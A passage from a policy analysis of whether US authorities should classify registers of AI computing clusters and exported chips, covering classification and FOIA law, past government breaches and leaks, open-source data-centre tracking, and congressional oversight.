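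The government sometimes goes further and relies on a "mosaic theory", which training slides from the Department of Justice describe. Under this theory, an agency may classify an unclassified item that it controls if the item would reveal a secret when combined with public information. BIS might therefore classify Larkmoor's chip count alone, as the last figure someone would need to work out a national total. The theory is in tension with the doubt rule, because almost any fact could be the last one needed to reveal some secret.

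A critic could call the arrangement incoherent, because an official might face prosecution for giving a journalist a list that the journalist could lawfully assemble by phoning twelve companies. Any one of those companies could also compromise the secret by talking, and the government would have no legal means of stopping it.

The reply is that the register does harm that the separate facts do not. A foreign service that wanted to compile it independently would have to find every site, persuade or trick the owners into talking, and guess which figures were exaggerated. With the register, it would have confirmed figures without that work. Intelligence agencies plainly see value in compiling open material, which can tell analysts a good deal even without secret intelligence. France 24's *Cyberattack exposes unclassified information from CIA system, US media reports* describes an intrusion,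 which came to light in November 2026, into a computer network that sifts public sources for insights. But officials said the breach had exposed nothing classified, so the agencies evidently keep at least some of their compiled material unclassified.

The reply holds as long as the companies have not published enough for an outsider to rebuild the list. If all twelve announced their addresses and capacities, anyone with a map of the grid could identify the substation in the example, and the register would add little except confirmation. The legal case for classifying a register therefore weakens as companies disclose more, and it is weaker for large clusters at home than for individual chips abroad.

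### How long the secret lasts and who can object

An official who classifies something must set a date or event on which the secrecy ends. If the official can't set an earlier date, the limit is ten years, or up to 25 if the information will stay sensitive that long. Nothing may remain classified indefinitely, though the order makes exceptions, such as for the identities of human sources. Secrecy about Larkmoor's chip count would naturally end when the company retires the chips. A busy official might well write "ten years" instead, and by then the count would have only historical value.

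If BIS updated the register every quarter, each edition would contain new information with a new date, so the editions would be declassified one by one, oldest first, while the current one stayed classified. Someone who wanted to know how BIS had used the register in 2027 might have to wait until 2037.

The rules also make it easier to classify a record late than to withdraw a published one. BIS could keep the register unclassified at first and classify it later, even after receiving a FOIA request, provided that the head of the agency, the deputy or a designated senior official took part and decided document by document. But once officials have declassified and released information, they can reclassify it only if, among other conditions, they can recover it without drawing attention to it, which is almost never possible on the internet. A government that is unsure about its compute record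 therefore loses few legal options by keeping it confidential but unclassified at first, although a spy could copy it in the meantime.

Obama wrote that anyone with authorised access who believes in good faith that a classification is wrong is "encouraged and expected" to challenge it, and he forbade retribution. At the Department of Commerce, an employee first raises the matter informally with a security office and can then write to one of the three classifiers. The letter only has to ask why the information is classified, but everyone must respect the marking until the challenge is decided. Former national security officials say in The Steady State's *An Open Letter to Current Federal National Security Employees Regarding Classification* (2026) that fewer federal employees know of this duty than of the duty to keep secrets.

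Anyone who loses at the agency can appeal to a panel of senior officials from across the government, whose decisions only the President can overturn. ISOO reported in August 2026 that more than 1,200 appeals were waiting before the panel, over half of them because an agency had missed its own deadline. The new procedures may shorten the queue, but for now a BIS analyst who thought the register was overprotected could expect a long wait.

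Larkmoor could not use this route unless some of its staff had clearance and access to the register. Like any member of the public, it could ask the department to review a classified document for release, if it could describe the document well enough for officials to find it. It could also request the register under FOIA and sue if refused. FOIA's exemption for classified records applies only to those that were properly classified, so a judge could consider whether the register was. Even if Larkmoor won on that point, it might not see the register, because BIS could then withhold the same data under the confidentiality clause.

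### An equivalent of nuclear secrecy

Congress has created one category of information that is secret no matter who produces it. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which built on a 1946 Act, defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material that goes into them, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call such data "born secret". A physicist who works out a weapon design at home, with no government contract, has created Restricted Data. The data stay secret until the government decides it can release them without undue risk.

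This is the opposite of the approach in Executive Order 13526, under which information is open until an official classifies it, and officials can classify only information the government already has some claim to. The order leaves Restricted Data to the Atomic Energy Act. BIS could not create a similar category for compute by regulation, because the order and the Act are the Department of Commerce's only bases for classifying information, according to the department's *Classification, Declassification, and Public Availability of National Security Information*.

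The constitutionality of the nuclear category is uncertain. In 1979 the government sued to stop a magazine, *The Progressive*, from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, which its author had pieced together from public sources and interviews. A federal judge blocked publication, but the government dropped the case about six months later, after a newspaper had printed similar material. No higher court ever decided whether Congress could forbid private citizens to publish what they had worked out for themselves. With that question still open even for hydrogen bombs, a law that stopped a company from describing its own building would surely face a serious First Amendment challenge.

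Such a law would have to define the secret data precisely enough for people to know when they held it, perhaps by the size of a cluster and the kind of detail. It would have to forbid private parties to disclose the data, and set penalties. It would also have to let companies keep using their own information and share it with builders, lenders and electricity suppliers, who would then have to keep it secret too. Some agency would have to release data that no longer needed protection, and Congress would have to decide what to do about information already in newspapers and planning files.

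The nuclear law was easier to apply because the US government owned almost all the relevant material and factories when Congress wrote its first version. AI clusters developed in a commercial market. Their owners describe them to investors to raise money and to local officials to get permits, and a duty of secrecy would interfere with both.

The same Act contains a narrower model. It lets the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees civilian nuclear plants, forbid anyone to disclose detailed security measures at those plants. This "Safeguards Information" is not classified, but private operators have to protect it and face penalties if they fail. A similar provision for compute could cover Larkmoor's guards and network defences but not its address or chip count. That would fill the main gap in the present law, because the classification order cannot cover Larkmoor's own copy of its security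 plan, which is probably the most dangerous document in the example.

### The UK, the EU and China

Ownership of the filing would hardly matter to whether British officials could classify it. They classify under a government-wide policy rather than a statute, and the policy covers all information the government collects or generates in its work. Its three levels are Official, Secret and Top Secret. Every government record is at least Official, so a filing would start there, and officials could classify a combined register as Secret if they judged the threat serious enough.

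The criminal law in Britain also depends less on markings. Under the National Security Act 2023, people who give a foreign power "protected information" can go to prison for life if they know, or ought to know, that this harms the country's safety or interests. Information can be protected without a classification marking if it is reasonable to expect that access would be restricted for the country's safety. A separate offence covers trade secrets, so a spy who took Larkmoor's own inventory could face charges even if no official had seen it. The United States can also prosecute that kind of theft, under the Economic Espionage Act of 1996.

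EU institutions can classify information at four levels if its disclosure could prejudice the interests of the Union or of a member state. The EU's AI Act requires developers to notify the European Commission of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold that BIS proposed, and relies on a duty of confidentiality to protect what they submit. The Act does not create a register of clusters, and a full compute record would more likely be a national one. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states and let a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests, so a state that classified its own list could refuse to show it to EU institutions.

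China's law gives officials the most room to classify records. The revised Law on Guarding State Secrets, in force since May 2024, covers matters of national security and national interest, including economic development, science and technology. It also has a version of the compilation rule, which requires government bodies and other organisations to tighten control over data that become state secrets once aggregated or linked. Companies and citizens must keep state secrets just as officials must, so a Chinese company in Larkmoor's position might no longer be free to discuss its own chips.

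## How much classification protects the records from spies

A foreign intelligence service could use a full compute record to rank targets, learn how companies guard their models and what they plan to train, and see which smuggling routes US officials had found. Classification reduces this gain only when it stops a theft that would have succeeded against an ordinary government system, and only for facts the service could not get elsewhere.

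### What a classified system adds

The biggest practical difference is that officials read Secret material on computers with no ordinary connection to the internet, so a hacker abroad can't reach them with a forged login or an infected attachment. Someone has to carry malware onto those computers by hand, which does happen. William Lynn, then the US deputy defense secretary, wrote in 2010 that a foreign intelligence agency had put malicious code on a flash drive that someone plugged into a military laptop in the Middle East in 2008. The code spread undetected through classified and unclassified systems.

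Investigators look into the debts, foreign ties and past conduct of everyone who applies for a clearance, which should screen out some of the people a foreign intelligence service could recruit. Readers must also need the information for their work, which in principle limits how many people see it.

Agencies also monitor users of classified networks more closely than most office workers are monitored. In 2011 President Obama ordered every agency with classified computers to set up a programme for detecting insiders who misuse them. But an agency can log who opens a file on any system, so this advantage depends on how closely it would monitor an unclassified one. Criminal penalties may deter an employee, but a hacker working for a foreign government from inside that country has little reason to fear a US court.

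None of these measures protects the data before they reach the classified network. Larkmoor, the invented company in Ohio, would still have to send its figures to BIS. If it emailed them, as BIS proposed for the quarterly notices, they would sit on an ordinary mail server until an official moved them, and a copy would stay in Larkmoor's sent folder. A secure filing portal would protect the figures at this stage, whether or not BIS later classified them.

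A classified network also has to be run well, and the Commerce Department has a poor record of doing so. In *The Department Mismanaged, Neglected, and Wasted Money* (2022), its inspector general concluded that officials had neglected the security requirements for the department's "national security systems", the category that includes classified networks. The department had also wasted at least $380,000 on a system that it did not use. It may have improved since then, but a more recent inspection is needed to show whether records marked Secret at Commerce would get Secret-level protection.

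### Break-ins at Commerce, Treasury and the chemical register

Sipress (2006) reported in the Washington Post article *Computer System Under Attack* that hackers working through Chinese internet servers had forced BIS to replace hundreds of workstations and block regular internet use for more than a month. CRN's *Chinese Hackers Hit Commerce Department* reported that Mark Foulon, the acting under secretary, had told colleagues in August that hackers had successfully attacked unattended workstations overnight. He later wrote that internet access was itself "a vulnerability that we cannot mitigate".

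It is unclear what the hackers got, or whom they worked for. InternetNews' *Hackers Target Commerce Dept. Computers* reports that a BIS spokesman said there was no evidence that they had compromised the bureau's data. That is less reassuring than it sounds, because BIS had found rootkits, software that hides an intruder's presence. OODA Loop (2006), a security news site, pointed out that hackers from anywhere could have hijacked vulnerable computers in China to stage the attack. The case gives better evidence about the remedy. BIS protected itself through isolation from the internet, the main feature of a classified network, without classifying anything, and its staff found it harder to work.

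Investigators know far more about the theft of Commerce Department email in 2023. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) attributes the theft to Storm-0558, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government. The Board, a US panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents, found that the group had obtained a signing key Microsoft created in 2016 and used it to forge the tokens that mail servers accept as proof that a user has logged in. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a flaw let it open government accounts too.

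The hackers got into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including that of Gina Raimondo, then Secretary of Commerce. They had access to some of the accounts for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. When the Board finished its review in March 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the hackers had obtained the key. BIS made its email proposal less than six months later.

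It is just as worrying that the hackers might have kept reading for much longer if the State Department had bought a cheaper licence. The department noticed the theft first because its premium licence recorded every access to a mailbox and it had written its own alert to search those records. The alert had given false alarms before, and the activity that set it off could have been normal. Microsoft then identified the other 21 organisations.

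In late 2024 hackers reached the Treasury through BeyondTrust, which supplied it with remote-access software. The Associated Press' *Treasury says Chinese hackers remotely accessed documents in 'major' cyber incident* (2024) reports that the Treasury blamed Chinese hackers and told legislators they had accessed several workstations and some unclassified documents. The Treasury did not say how many workstations or what kind of documents. SecurityWeek cites a CNN report, based on three unnamed officials, that the hackers had breached systems of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for security risks. Fortune (2025) cites a Washington Post report that they had also entered the office that administers sanctions.

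If the unnamed officials were right, the investment committee's case is a close parallel to a theft of compute records. Companies file detailed commercial information with the committee, and the Defense Production Act, the statute BIS relied on in 2024, requires officials to keep those filings confidential. The theft would show that a foreign state wanted confidential company filings and could reach the systems around them, but not how many filings the state read or whether the committee's classified analysis was ever at risk.

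The closest match is an online register of dangerous chemical plants kept by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Plants described their hazards, weak points and security plans in it so that the government could check their defences against terrorists. An intruder had access to the system from 23 to 26 January 2024, according to CISA's *Chemical Security Assessment Tool (CSAT) Ivanti Notification*. CISA warned that the intruder might have seen all these documents but found no evidence that the intruder had taken any data. Congress had let the programme's legal authority lapse six months earlier, so the intruder reached a register that the government was no longer adding to. BIS is in a similar position with the answers to its 2024 survey.

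CISA had not classified the register, but The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that the agency had encrypted the data and hidden the keys from the kind of access the intruder had. The encryption may therefore have protected the data, though CISA was unsure enough to warn every company involved. According to an official notice quoted in a letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, much of the information about the sites "may be publicly available", but the personal details of the 506,191 people whom companies had submitted for vetting generally were not.

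### Leaks from classified systems

The US government once classified a list much like a compute register, and it leaked anyway. In February 2009 the State Department sent its embassies a list of foreign sites whose loss could badly harm the United States, and asked them to update it. The list included pipelines, ports, mines, vaccine makers and the places where undersea cables come ashore. Many of the sites were well known individually, but the department marked the cable Secret and barred sharing it with foreign governments. WikiLeaks, a group that publishes leaked documents, posted it online in December 2010.

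Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst in Iraq, had copied the cable along with some 250,000 others from the State Department. She had a clearance and used SIPRNet, the Secret network where the department shared its cables with the armed forces. Hundreds of thousands of people could use the network, though soldiers had little need for most of the cables. The department had shared them widely because investigators of the September 2001 attacks had criticised agencies for hoarding information.

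A State Department spokesman said at the time that the list could give al-Qaeda a set of targets. No one seems to have publicly traced an attack to it since. This is weak evidence that such lists are harmless, because few groups had both the means and the wish to attack a foreign cable landing, and a state might save the information for a war. But it should lower confidence that losing a list of sites leads quickly to disaster.

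The 2023 leak involved more sensitive documents. Jack Teixeira, a 21-year-old who maintained computer systems for the Massachusetts Air National Guard, had a Top Secret clearance. In 2022 he began posting classified intelligence to a chat group on Discord, a messaging service popular with gamers. That autumn, superiors caught him looking into intelligence he did not need and warned him, but he kept his access. The documents spread to other sites, and the leak became public only in April 2023. A court later sentenced him to 15 years in prison. Vetting, warnings and the threat of severe penalties had not stopped him from posting for months.

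The Manning and Teixeira cases show that a classified system can lose a great deal through one person. They are weaker evidence about a small register, because Manning and Teixeira could browse large networks, whereas BIS might give the full register to fifty analysts and log every page they opened. The number of readers probably matters more than whether the register is marked Secret or Top Secret. Those readers would still have to include a technician who maintains the system.

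Outsiders broke into the unclassified systems, while cleared insiders leaked from the classified ones. That fits the theory behind separate networks, which keep out distant hackers but can do little about someone with a password. The number of cases doesn't show which kind of system is safer, however, because nobody outside the government knows how many systems of each kind hold comparable data or how often spies have tried to get into them.

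The known cases are also a biased sample. Manning and Teixeira were easy to notice because their documents appeared on the internet, whereas a spy who copied the same files would have kept quiet. Aldrich Ames, an officer at the US Central Intelligence Agency, sold secrets to Moscow for nine years before his arrest in 1994. Agencies may also keep a breach of a classified network secret, while the law requires them to tell Congress about major incidents on unclassified networks. The known cases leave out undetected thefts from both kinds of network, and it is hard to guess which kind has more of them.

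### What outsiders already know about large data centres

Classification protects only what a spy could not learn by other means, and open sources reveal a lot. Epoch AI, the research group whose list of models BIS cited in 2024, publishes a dataset on computing clusters that relies mainly on company disclosures and news reports. When Epoch AI launched a newer dataset with 13 of the largest US data centres, it explained that it uses satellite images and permits to verify each site's size and construction progress.

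Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how its researchers find AI data centres. They usually start from a news story, a company announcement or another database, which may give only a county. Then they search satellite pictures of the area for cooling units with fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. For example, after reading that Amazon was building in Madison County, Mississippi, they found freshly cleared land there with buildings like those of an Amazon data centre they already knew in Indiana.

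Permit applications reveal much of the rest. Backup generators burn diesel, so owners normally need an air-quality permit, and the application lists the generators and their power. Some applications include the address, the owner's name, the number of planned buildings and even blueprints. Local governments put many of these documents online.

Epoch then estimates how much power the computers can draw from their cooling equipment, since nearly all the electricity they use turns into heat. Its researchers count the cooling units, measure the fans and compare them with the specifications of hundreds of commercial products. At a Google building in Omaha, they counted seven cooling towers with two fans each and calculated a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly what a permit implied.

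The method is sometimes less accurate. Epoch estimates that its figure for computing power supply is within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. The researchers first estimated 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, far too much for the building, because they had mistaken one type of cooling equipment for another. Standard Amazon buildings have no obvious fans outside, so the cooling method does not work on them.

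Incomplete coverage is a bigger limitation of Epoch's data-centre dataset. On 3 December 2026, Epoch estimated that the dataset contained 46% of the AI computing capacity in use worldwide (90% confidence interval: 30% to 79%). An article reposted on the social network Poliverso quotes Epoch's estimate for November 2025 as 15%. If the two figures are comparable, coverage tripled in about a year. Coverage is presumably higher in the United States, where most of the listed sites are.

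Epoch finds it harder to spot sites below 100 megawatts. A cluster of H100 chips at the threshold BIS proposed in 2024 would need about 140 megawatts, so it would probably be large enough to notice. But newer chips do more computation with the same electricity, so a cluster of them might reach the threshold on less than 100 megawatts.

Foreign governments can do at least as well as a research group. They can buy the same pictures, and the larger powers have their own satellites. They may also be able to buy finished analysis. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* mentions a model of the industry that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies. Another vendor, SynMax, claims in its marketing to watch 886 data-centre campuses with weekly satellite images. The same methods also work on data centres in China. In November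 2026 Epoch published a report on a Huawei data centre at Horinger, in northern China, listed in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### What they cannot see

The number of chips is much less certain than the address. Epoch usually has to infer the type of chip from estimates of what the owner has bought, and then divide the site's power by the power each chip needs. Suppose the computers at a site use an estimated 100 megawatts. If each chip draws 1 kilowatt, or 1.74 with its share of the other equipment, the site holds about 57,000 chips. If the power estimate could be off by a factor of 1.4 either way, the true number could be anywhere from about 41,000 to 80,000, and a wrong guess about the type of chip would widen the range. The government's register would give the exact number, which would help an analyst estimate how quickly a company could train a model but would be of little use to a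 saboteur.

Epoch's researchers also admit that even a perfect analysis of a building may not show who rents it or how much of it they rent, because developers and cloud companies often keep their rental deals secret. Photographs don't show a company's plans either. A permit can show that a company will add a building next year, but not that it will start a very large training run in March, which the 2024 notices would have disclosed. Neither photographs nor permits show a company's security measures.

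Exported chips remain the least visible. *Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says that smugglers undoubtedly divert AI chips to China and other prohibited destinations, but that the exact volume is unknown.

Even for these chips, the government might not have the only copy of the location data. CSET's researchers favour having chips exchange signals with trusted servers, and recommend that an outside organisation certified by BIS run the servers. If BIS classified its record but left the servers on an ordinary network, a spy would target the servers instead. A spy could also target the location data that Nvidia's software collects from customers abroad.

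### The attacks on Gulf data centres

The strongest recent argument for hiding locations comes from the war that began in February 2026 with US and Israeli air strikes on Iran. On 1 March, drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The Indian Express' *Iran strikes AWS infra* quotes Amazon's account of structural damage, power cuts and water damage from putting out the fires. More than six months later, Amazon had restored only five computing services at each of the two locations, with over 130 still disrupted at each, according to *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in the Hindustan Times. Markovic (2026) reported in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* that some customers lost data permanently.

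Iran probably aimed at the data centres, but this is not certain. The Wall Street Journal described them as targets. Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war* (2026), written soon after the strikes, left open whether Iran had aimed at them. Iran's later threats make its interest in data centres clear. In the spring its Revolutionary Guards named Microsoft, Oracle, Nvidia and Google's parent company, accusing them of contributing to the attacks on Iran. In October *Inside America’s $2 trillion digital footprint in West Asia* (2026), from the state broadcaster Press TV, repeated the warning to American data centres in the region.

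These attacks show that a state will threaten commercial data centres in wartime and that the damage can last, but it is doubtful that secrecy would have helped. On 3 April Iran released a video threatening Stargate UAE, a large AI data centre under construction near Abu Dhabi for OpenAI and its partners. The video zoomed in on a spot in the desert, and Iran boasted in it that it could see what Google had hidden (IBTimes UK, *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi*, 2026). Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the location was right, and Reuters reported that it had not been public (The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, 2026).

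Iran seems to have found a site that its owners had kept quiet about, and nobody has publicly explained how. It may have had a spy or a stolen document, in which case guarding the records better might have helped. But a building site meant for a gigawatt of computers, next to an air base that Iran was already attacking, is hard to miss from above. If Iran spotted it that way, classifying the address would have achieved almost nothing.

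Emirati officials drew a similar lesson. Six people told Reuters that the officials were considering spreading later phases of the project over several places, adding air defences and building some facilities underground or inside mountains. These measures would still work if an enemy knew the addresses, and they probably protect a country within drone range of an enemy more than any secrecy order would. The danger to data centres inside the US comes mainly from saboteurs, who would gain less from the address than from knowing which transformer has no spare and when the guards change.

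### A rough estimate of the benefit

A simple calculation shows how the chance of theft and the public share of the record interact. All the figures in it are invented. Let the full damage be the harm a spy could do with the whole record if none of it were public. The damage that classification averts in a year is then:

(chance of loss without classification − chance of loss with it) × share of the record's value that is not public × full damage

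Suppose classification cuts the yearly chance of loss from 10% to 3%, and 40% of the record's value to a spy comes from information that is not public. Classification then averts 0.07 × 0.40 = 2.8% of the full damage a year, or $28 million if the full damage is $1 billion. If only 10% of the value comes from information that is not public, it averts 0.7%, or $7 million a year.

The comparison so far is with an ordinary government system, but BIS could instead build the isolated environment that the software industry's trade body asked for. The second row of the table shows this case, on the assumption that such a system would cut the chance of loss to 5% without classification.

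| If BIS did not classify the record, it would keep it on | Yearly chance of loss, without and with classification | Damage averted if 40% of the value is not public | Damage averted if 10% is not public |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary government system | 10% and 3% | 2.8% | 0.7% |
| A well-guarded unclassified system | 5% and 3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The largest result is 14 times the smallest, so people who agree on everything else can still disagree about whether to classify the records. Classification seems well worth a good deal of trouble if the records are full of secrets and would otherwise be kept on a mail server, but close to pointless if they list visible buildings and would otherwise be kept on a well-guarded system.

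The first view is a better fit for a file on defences or smuggling, while the second fits a list of large domestic clusters. If 90% of the value of a file on defences came from information that wasn't public, classifying it would avert 6.3% of the full damage compared with keeping it on an ordinary system, and 1.8% compared with a well-guarded one.

These results are probably too high, because a spy who failed at BIS could try the companies. If a spy could easily get half of the non-public value from the systems of companies or their suppliers, every figure would fall by half. The calculation also ignores that a foreign planner might greatly value confirmation that a public estimate is correct, so the public share may be worth less to a spy than it appears.

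### Evidence that would settle the point

BIS could measure now how much of its compute data is available from open sources. It could ask a team that had never seen the answers to its 2024 survey to reconstruct them from those sources, with six months and a budget for satellite pictures. Comparing the reconstruction with the actual answers would show, item by item, how much was really secret. The exercise should also cover chips abroad, for which there are few good estimates. For that part, BIS would need a sample of chips whose locations it had confirmed.

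The chance of loss is harder to measure, but the government could estimate it much better than outsiders relying on news reports. Inspectors general could count known intrusions and insider thefts at comparable classified and well-guarded unclassified systems, then divide by the years each system had been running. Some results would have to stay secret, and the count would still miss undetected thefts. Test attacks would help make up for this. The same team of government hackers could try to steal a planted file from a Secret network at Commerce, a well-guarded unclassified system and a few willing AI companies. If the team could steal the file from the companies in a week, securing the government's copy would do little to protect the records.

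## What the public and legislators could still see

Secrecy means fewer people can check what officials do with the record. Ordinary statutory confidentiality already causes much of this loss of oversight by keeping individual export records from the public. Classification would threaten most of what is left: published totals, a congressional committee's power to release records, and the freedom of auditors and employees to describe the problems they find.

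### What outsiders would want to check

People outside the executive would want to know whether the register is complete. If it missed a third of the large clusters, the officials relying on it might not notice. Outsiders could point out which operators were missing, but only if they could see which ones had filed.

They would also want to know whether BIS is catching smugglers. The number of seizures can't show this, because it rises both when inspectors get better and when there is more smuggling. It would help more to know how many exported chips BIS looked for, how it picked them, and how many it could not find.

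Licences and exemptions can favour particular companies. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a November rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher risk of diversion. Chips for companies with a US headquarters or parent are exempt if the companies file certain reports. This may be sensible, since BIS can put pressure on a US parent more easily, but it gives American cloud companies an advantage over local ones. A competitor in Malaysia might well want to know whether the exempt companies file their reports and whether BIS staff read them.

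Companies listed in the record would want to know who else uses their data. The Justice Department advised in *Disclosure of Information Collected Under the Export Administration Act* that the Commerce Department could give confidential export data to law enforcement and intelligence agencies without first finding that this served the national interest, because the confidentiality clause then in force barred only disclosure to the public. A company that reported its chips for one purpose might therefore never learn that another agency had used the report for something else.

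The table shows who could look into each question under different rules.

| What someone wants to check | Partly published | Confidential by statute, with or without a CUI label | Classified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the record complete? | Anyone can look for missing names | Committee staff and auditors can compare it with other sources | Cleared staff can do the same, but can't show outsiders the list |
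| Is BIS catching smugglers? | Anyone can see the results of checks, if BIS includes them | The public gets totals, and Congress can get details | The public gets totals only if an official clears them for release |
| Do licences favour anyone? | Competitors and journalists can compare decisions | A committee can compare them and vote to publish | A committee can compare them, but could hardly publish without the executive's consent |
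| Who else uses the data? | Anyone can see, if BIS publishes a list of recipients | Congress can ask | Congress can ask, and may get the answer behind closed doors |

### How a request for the record would fare

FOIA requires an agency to release the records people request unless one of nine exemptions applies. Exemption 1 covers classified records, and Exemption 3 covers information that another statute protects from disclosure.

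If BIS relied on Exemption 3, a judge would ask whether the statute it cited qualifies and whether that statute covers the information. A statute qualifies if it leaves the agency no discretion over withholding, sets particular criteria for withholding, or names particular types of information to be withheld. BIS would not have to show that releasing the record would harm anyone.

Exemption 1 has stricter formal requirements, but judges seldom reject an agency's claim under it. The record must be "in fact properly classified" under the executive order, so an official has to explain in a sworn statement what damage its release would cause. Judges give these statements substantial weight. They may also read the record in private, a power Congress added in 1974, over President Ford's veto, after the Supreme Court had ruled that judges could not question a classification marking.

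Someone who asked for a full compute record would therefore probably not get it, whether or not it was classified. If it was classified, BIS could also refuse to confirm or deny that the record exists, which the executive order allows when that fact is itself classified. For example, BIS might decline to say whether Larkmoor, the invented company in Ohio, was in the register.

### The Wisconsin Project case

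*Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control v. United States Department of Commerce* (2003), a ruling by the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, shows how much a confidentiality clause can keep from the public. The Wisconsin Project is a research group that works against the spread of nuclear weapons. In July 1999 it asked Commerce for records of all licence applications since the start of 1995 to export "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses, to China, India, Israel, Pakistan or Russia. It wanted the names of the applicants and end-users, the value and stated purpose of each sale, and each agency's recommendation. Commerce replied four weeks later with totals for the five countries and withheld much of the detail under Exemption 3.

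The group sued for the records, relying on a gap in the law. Congress had always passed the export statute as a temporary measure, and the latest version had expired in August 1994. The President had kept the controls going by executive order under a law on economic emergencies. The group argued that Exemption 3 requires a statute, and that none had been in force when the companies applied for their licences or when it asked for the records. Congress renewed the statute in November 2000, while the case was pending, and backdated the renewal to cover the gap. The statute expired again in August 2001, two weeks before the trial court ruled for Commerce.

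Two of the three appeal judges upheld that ruling. Judge Judith Rogers wrote that the test was whether Congress had recognised the dangers of releasing this kind of data. Congress had put a confidentiality clause in every export control statute since 1949. It had also passed the emergency law expecting Presidents to use it to keep the export regulations in force when those statutes lapsed, and knowing that the regulations provided for confidentiality. Rogers thought the group's strict reading would defeat what Congress intended.

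Judge Raymond Randolph dissented. He argued that the export statute had expired and had no more force than the Sedition Act of 1798, and that the emergency law did not mention it. Exemption 3 required a statute, he said, and neither an executive order nor a committee's report was one. He wrote that the majority was relying only on the intention behind a law that no longer existed.

Randolph seems to have had the stronger argument about the wording, but his objection would not help anyone requesting a compute record today. The 2018 export control statute has no expiry date, and its confidentiality clause, which the Chip Security Act would use, cites Exemption 3 by number.

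The US government can withhold even a list of names. In *Lessner v. United States Department of Commerce* (1987), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court in the western United States, let the department withhold the names of companies and individuals licensed to export to the Soviet Union. The judges concluded that Congress had mainly wanted to protect exporters from their competitors, but had also wanted a blanket rule so that courts would not have to decide case by case what counted as a commercial secret. In 1979 the House had considered disclosing the goods, quantities and destinations six months after each licence, without names or prices, but it chose an amendment that kept more information secret.

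Commerce won both cases with an ordinary confidentiality clause, so it is hard to argue that classification is the main threat to public access. The Chip Security Act's design already keeps the public from seeing individual entries, and a Secret marking would make little difference.

The answers to BIS's 2024 survey, which section 705(d) of the Defense Production Act protects, may be easier to get. In 1978 the D.C. Circuit held that the confidentiality clause in an earlier export statute was too broad for Exemption 3, because it referred to information obtained under that statute without naming particular types. Congress rewrote the clause the next year. Section 705(d) doesn't name particular types of information either, so a requester could argue that it has the same flaw. BIS could still use Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential business information and would probably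 cover most of the answers.

### What totals can and cannot show

The public still gets mainly totals. According to Mondaq's *BIS FY2025 Annual Report Signals Major Increase In Export Enforcement*, BIS carried out 1,840 checks on customers and shipments in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 after the goods had left. It also seized goods 232 times and added 142 organisations to the Entity List. These figures give a rough idea of how hard BIS is working, but to answer the question about smuggling, readers would also need to know how many of the checks concerned AI chips and how many chips were missing.

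A correct total can also mislead. BIS reported granting only 16 new licences to Entity List companies in the last three quarters of 2025, but it approved 879,000 AI chips for Chinese customers between December 2025 and May 2026. The first figure alone could suggest that BIS had nearly stopped sales to risky Chinese buyers. Both figures can be right, because the periods barely overlap and a Chinese company can be a military concern to the Pentagon without being on the Entity List. A licence count also doesn't show the size of each sale, which can be large: in April 2026 Nvidia applied to sell 40,800 chips to a single buyer.

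Totals reveal more about each company when the record covers only a few. Suppose BIS published the combined capacity of large clusters in Ohio as 2.7 × 10^20 operations per second, and only Larkmoor and one rival had clusters there. Larkmoor could subtract its own 1.2 × 10^20 and learn that its rival had 1.5 × 10^20. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to report in 2024, so it might have had to publish a single national figure, or none.

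Classification could keep even the national compute total from the public. Under a confidentiality clause, publishing a total is usually harmless because it does not reveal what any one company filed. In a classified register, the total may be the main secret, and any employee who calculated it would have to mark it as classified. Congress could require an unclassified total by law. Without such a law, the officials the public wanted to check would decide whether to release one.

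### What Congress gets now

Legislators have much better access than the public. Section 1761(h), in the U.S. Code's *§ 4820. Enforcement*, lets either a committee's chair or its senior minority member request the data, so the opposition can look at the record even if the majority doesn't want to. The law's 1979 predecessor, reprinted in ProPublica's *50 USC App 2411(c)(1)*, gave committees the same right.

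Commerce also cannot use the section to withhold data from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff may disclose companies' confidential filings only to Congress, but they can publish their conclusions. For example, they could report that BIS had failed to follow up on a fifth of the missing chips, without naming the chips' owners.

Brian Mast relied on the 2018 statute when he released the China licensing records in November 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) called the release the most detailed public disclosure in the statute's history. The records came with the required statement that secrecy was contrary to the national interest, but the announcement credits Mast and does not mention a vote by the full committee.

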